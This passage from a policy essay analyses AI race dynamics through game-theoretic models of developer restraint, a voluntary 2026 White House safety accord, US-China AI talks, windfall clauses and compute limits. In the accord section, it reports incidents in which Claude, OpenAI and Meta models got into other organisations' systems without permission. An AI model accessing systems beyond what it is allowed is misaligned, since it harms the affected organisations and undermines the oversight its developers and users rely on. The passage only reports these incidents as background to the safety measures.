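Having more rivals makes it harder for a developer to be confident that all of them will hold back. Suppose one racing rival is enough to cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back. A developer with three rivals can be 73 percent sure that they all will, which is enough in this example for it to hold back too. With four rivals it can be only 66 percent sure, which is too low, so it races. Nobody in this group wants to cheat, so reliable inspections would help them more than fines.

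A larger prize can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff from racing against a careful rival were 55 instead of 45, the developer would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Greater fear of a disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. Which game developers are playing therefore depends on how dangerous they think AGI is. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would favour a pause if everyone paused, which fits an assurance game, but they don't have to act on those statements while no such pause is on offer.

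### What one developer can achieve alone

Gan calculates what happens if only one of the three developers slows to the pace set by the common rule. That developer cuts capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 0.06 percent, but its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

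By Gan's formulas, about 14 of those 18 percentage points come from the careful developer's own systems becoming less dangerous, and only about four come from its rivals' response. But the careful developer's chance of winning falls from one in three to about 1 percent. Milder restraint reduces that chance less, but it also reduces the risk less. If the developer cuts its research to 10 percent, its rivals' research goes to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three had made the same cut.

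When one developer slows down, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win, but they don't always slow down too. If the prize is most of what they hope for, they have less left to gain by hurrying, so they slow down. If the prize is small compared with the rest of their value, the effect of a month's head start on their odds matters more, and they speed up. That effect is largest in an even contest between two developers.

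In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to one developer's small act of restraint only if the prize makes up more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the industry's value, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize is enough. With three it must exceed half, and with five it must exceed three quarters. A larger prize therefore makes rivals more likely to slow down when one developer does, even though it makes them race harder in the first place.

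Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitment. They find that one firm's credible promise to be slower and safer should lead its competitors to slow down too. A slower competitor leaves the others more time, so they lose less by moving resources into safety. In the simplified version of their model used earlier, the effect is in the same direction but small. Two firms with four units of resources each both put 28.3 percent into speed. If one commits to 25 percent, the other drops to 27.7 percent. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 15.0 to 15.2, and its rival's from 15.0 to 16.8.

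Both firms gain, but the one that made the promise gains less. Once its rival has slowed, that firm would do better by returning to its old pace, so the rival has to believe that the firm can't do so. A public promise is weak evidence of this if the firm's board can revise it, as Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment showed.

### The White House Accord

American developers have reached agreements on safety but not on speed. In August 2026, the largest companies and the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government kept the rules private, and smaller developers were unhappy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

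On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, with the leaders of the chipmaker Nvidia and five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
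- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The agreement came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents.

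The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Safety advocates objected that a moral obligation is not enforceable, The News International reported in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

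The best argument for the accord is that outside audits put a developer at less of a disadvantage when its main rivals undergo them too. Regular meetings could also give the companies practice at agreeing on harder things. But Wheeler's criticism is serious, because a company that decides what its auditor examines can avoid the questions it least wants to answer. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the results.

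Even good audits might reduce risk less than expected. Gan considers what would happen if safety research became 25 percent more productive. If developers kept using 50 percent of their compute for capability research, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would respond to the lower danger by raising that share to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

A limit on speed would also raise a harder problem under competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. An agreement to delay better models could look like that kind of agreement. Gan cites a law firm's view that even the accord's meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. The US Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", under which it weighs their benefits against the harm to competition instead of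 banning them outright.

Gan would treat limits on the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that the model can't be used to prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Regulators would have reason to be suspicious, because the common rule more than triples each developer's expected final payoff in the same model. A small group can agree more easily on safety, but also on exploiting its customers. If a government set the limit by law, the companies wouldn't have to negotiate it among themselves, but an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

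### Two states racing for a risky technology

No court can enforce a contract between the United States and China, so each has to consider what the other would do without a binding contract. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that want to be first to use a powerful technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may learn more over time. A state can wait, or deploy a version up to the limit of what it knows. Versions closer to that limit give it a better chance of winning but are more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At the highest level of knowledge, a state can deploy safely.

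Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity. Suppose both states are at the middle level. If both wait for full mastery, each has an even chance of losing, which costs it e/2 on average. If one deploys a cautious version early, the attempt ends the race with probability p, and d is the part of p in which it ends in disaster. The attempt removes the expected loss whenever it ends the race, so the state deploys early if

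p × e/2 > d.

With p at 14 percent and d at 1 percent, the states wait only if enmity is below about 0.14. The next table extends this example to a race between one state at the middle level and one at the lowest. A version at the limit of a state's knowledge now carries an 11 percent danger per attempt, and both states learn slowly. The figures show the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules.

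| Enmity | One state ahead | Both states level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

When enmity is 0.9, the state that is behind considers defeat almost as bad as a disaster, and it will probably be defeated if it waits. It therefore gambles on the only version it can build, at 11 percent danger each time, although catching up would let it build an equally powerful version at only 1 percent danger. When enmity is 0.5, it waits. A state also waits if it is so far behind that gambling would hardly ever work, even if it considers defeat very bad.

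Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that outsiders might reduce the danger by helping a desperate follower catch up or helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. They warn against treating either as a general rule and think reducing enmity may be better, since more enmity never makes the race safer.

Making the technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful available version carries a 22 percent danger, both states avoid it, and the overall risk is about 4 percent. If safety research cuts the danger to 15 percent, both use it immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 16 percent. Further research then reduces the risk, because both states are already taking as much risk as they can. In Gan's model, developers responded to safer technology by taking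 more risk, but this offset only part of the benefit. Here the extra risk-taking outweighs the benefit, because a small safety improvement can change a state's decision from waiting to deploying.

The main results also hold with three or more states. Stafford and colleagues suspect that extra rivals would increase the risk when states can steal each other's secrets, because each state would have less chance of winning if it waited until the technology was safe.

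### Where the United States and China stand

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 26 September, just after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later, on the day of the accord, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

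The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle it. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

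So far the United States and China have agreed only on measures that don't slow either of them down. Their other positions are what one would expect given which country is ahead. A country that is behind gains from shared rules that slow the one in front, so Xi's appeals are weak evidence that China would accept limits if it were ahead. Trump's refusal is more informative, because he gave the American lead as his reason.

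### Does the computing gap calm the race?

Epoch AI's estimate that one of China's largest data centres is 7 percent the size of Colossus 2 may overstate the American lead, because it compares single sites and China can spread its chips over many. The gap between the two countries' models is also much smaller, with the best Chinese models only some months behind.

In Stafford and colleagues' terms, China may therefore be a capable follower, which is dangerous if enmity is high. A lasting chip shortage could leave it too far behind to gamble. American policy is pushing in that direction, and in mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it may still buy because it wants to build its own. He added that it is probably many years behind. But restrictions meant to hold a country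 back may also convince it that losing would be intolerable.

A large lead gives the United States room to slow down without being overtaken, but its government wants to keep that lead, which Bessent argued is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American companies also compete with one another, and a lead over China doesn't reduce that pressure. The gap probably makes a reckless Chinese deployment less likely for now, but it has also made the United States less interested in an agreement. An agreement will be harder to reach if China closes the gap while the two countries remain hostile.

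### Fewer developers, shared profits or less compute

Mergers would leave fewer parties to negotiate with and monitor. Gan's model gives a lower risk for two developers than for three, but that comparison also removes the third developer's compute. If two of the three merged and kept all their chips, the merged developer could finish in about 14 months instead of 18 while devoting the same share of its compute to research. A merger meant to reduce competitive pressure would therefore also need a limit on the merged developer's speed. Merging American and Chinese projects would remove the most hostile rivalry, but Trump has said he "would rather not integrate".

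Under a windfall clause, every developer pledges to donate part of its winnings. In Bova and colleagues' version, larger groups need larger pledges. Suppose n developers are as hostile as possible, value donations as much as their own success, and differ in capability as little as in the earlier example of five developers. The pledge that eliminates the risk is then

1 − 1/n.

The required pledge is 50 percent for two developers, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. If developers value donations only half as much as money they keep, it rises to 67 percent for two and 95 percent for ten. A windfall clause therefore requires the largest pledges from the largest groups, where an agreement is already hardest to reach. The winner must also honor the clause, even though it might be powerful enough to keep everything, and a larger prize increases the temptation to do so.

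Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a developer's intentions, which is an advantage of limiting computing power. But in Gan's model, a freeze on chips lowers the risk less than a shared rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute. If nobody could add chips after the period begins and developers still put half their compute into capability research, then by Gan's formulas the period would last about 32 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 63 percent. Under the shared rule, with compute still growing, the period would last 30 months and the risk would fall to 47 percent.

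The difference comes from when the delay happens. With a low research share, developers spend most of the extra time at the start, when their models are weak, and later pass through the dangerous levels quickly with the chips they have added. A freeze on chips keeps them longer at the most dangerous levels. This depends on Gan's assumption that a powerful model is dangerous for every month it exists. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give another reason for caution. In their model, when there are few firms, those with less compute put a smaller share of it into safety.

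A compute limit also has to cover rented compute. The American restrictions announced in November cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, because controls on chip sales alone would still have allowed this. Restrictions that one country imposes on another are a way to win the race rather than an agreement to slow it. A shared compute limit would require the United States to let China count American chips too.
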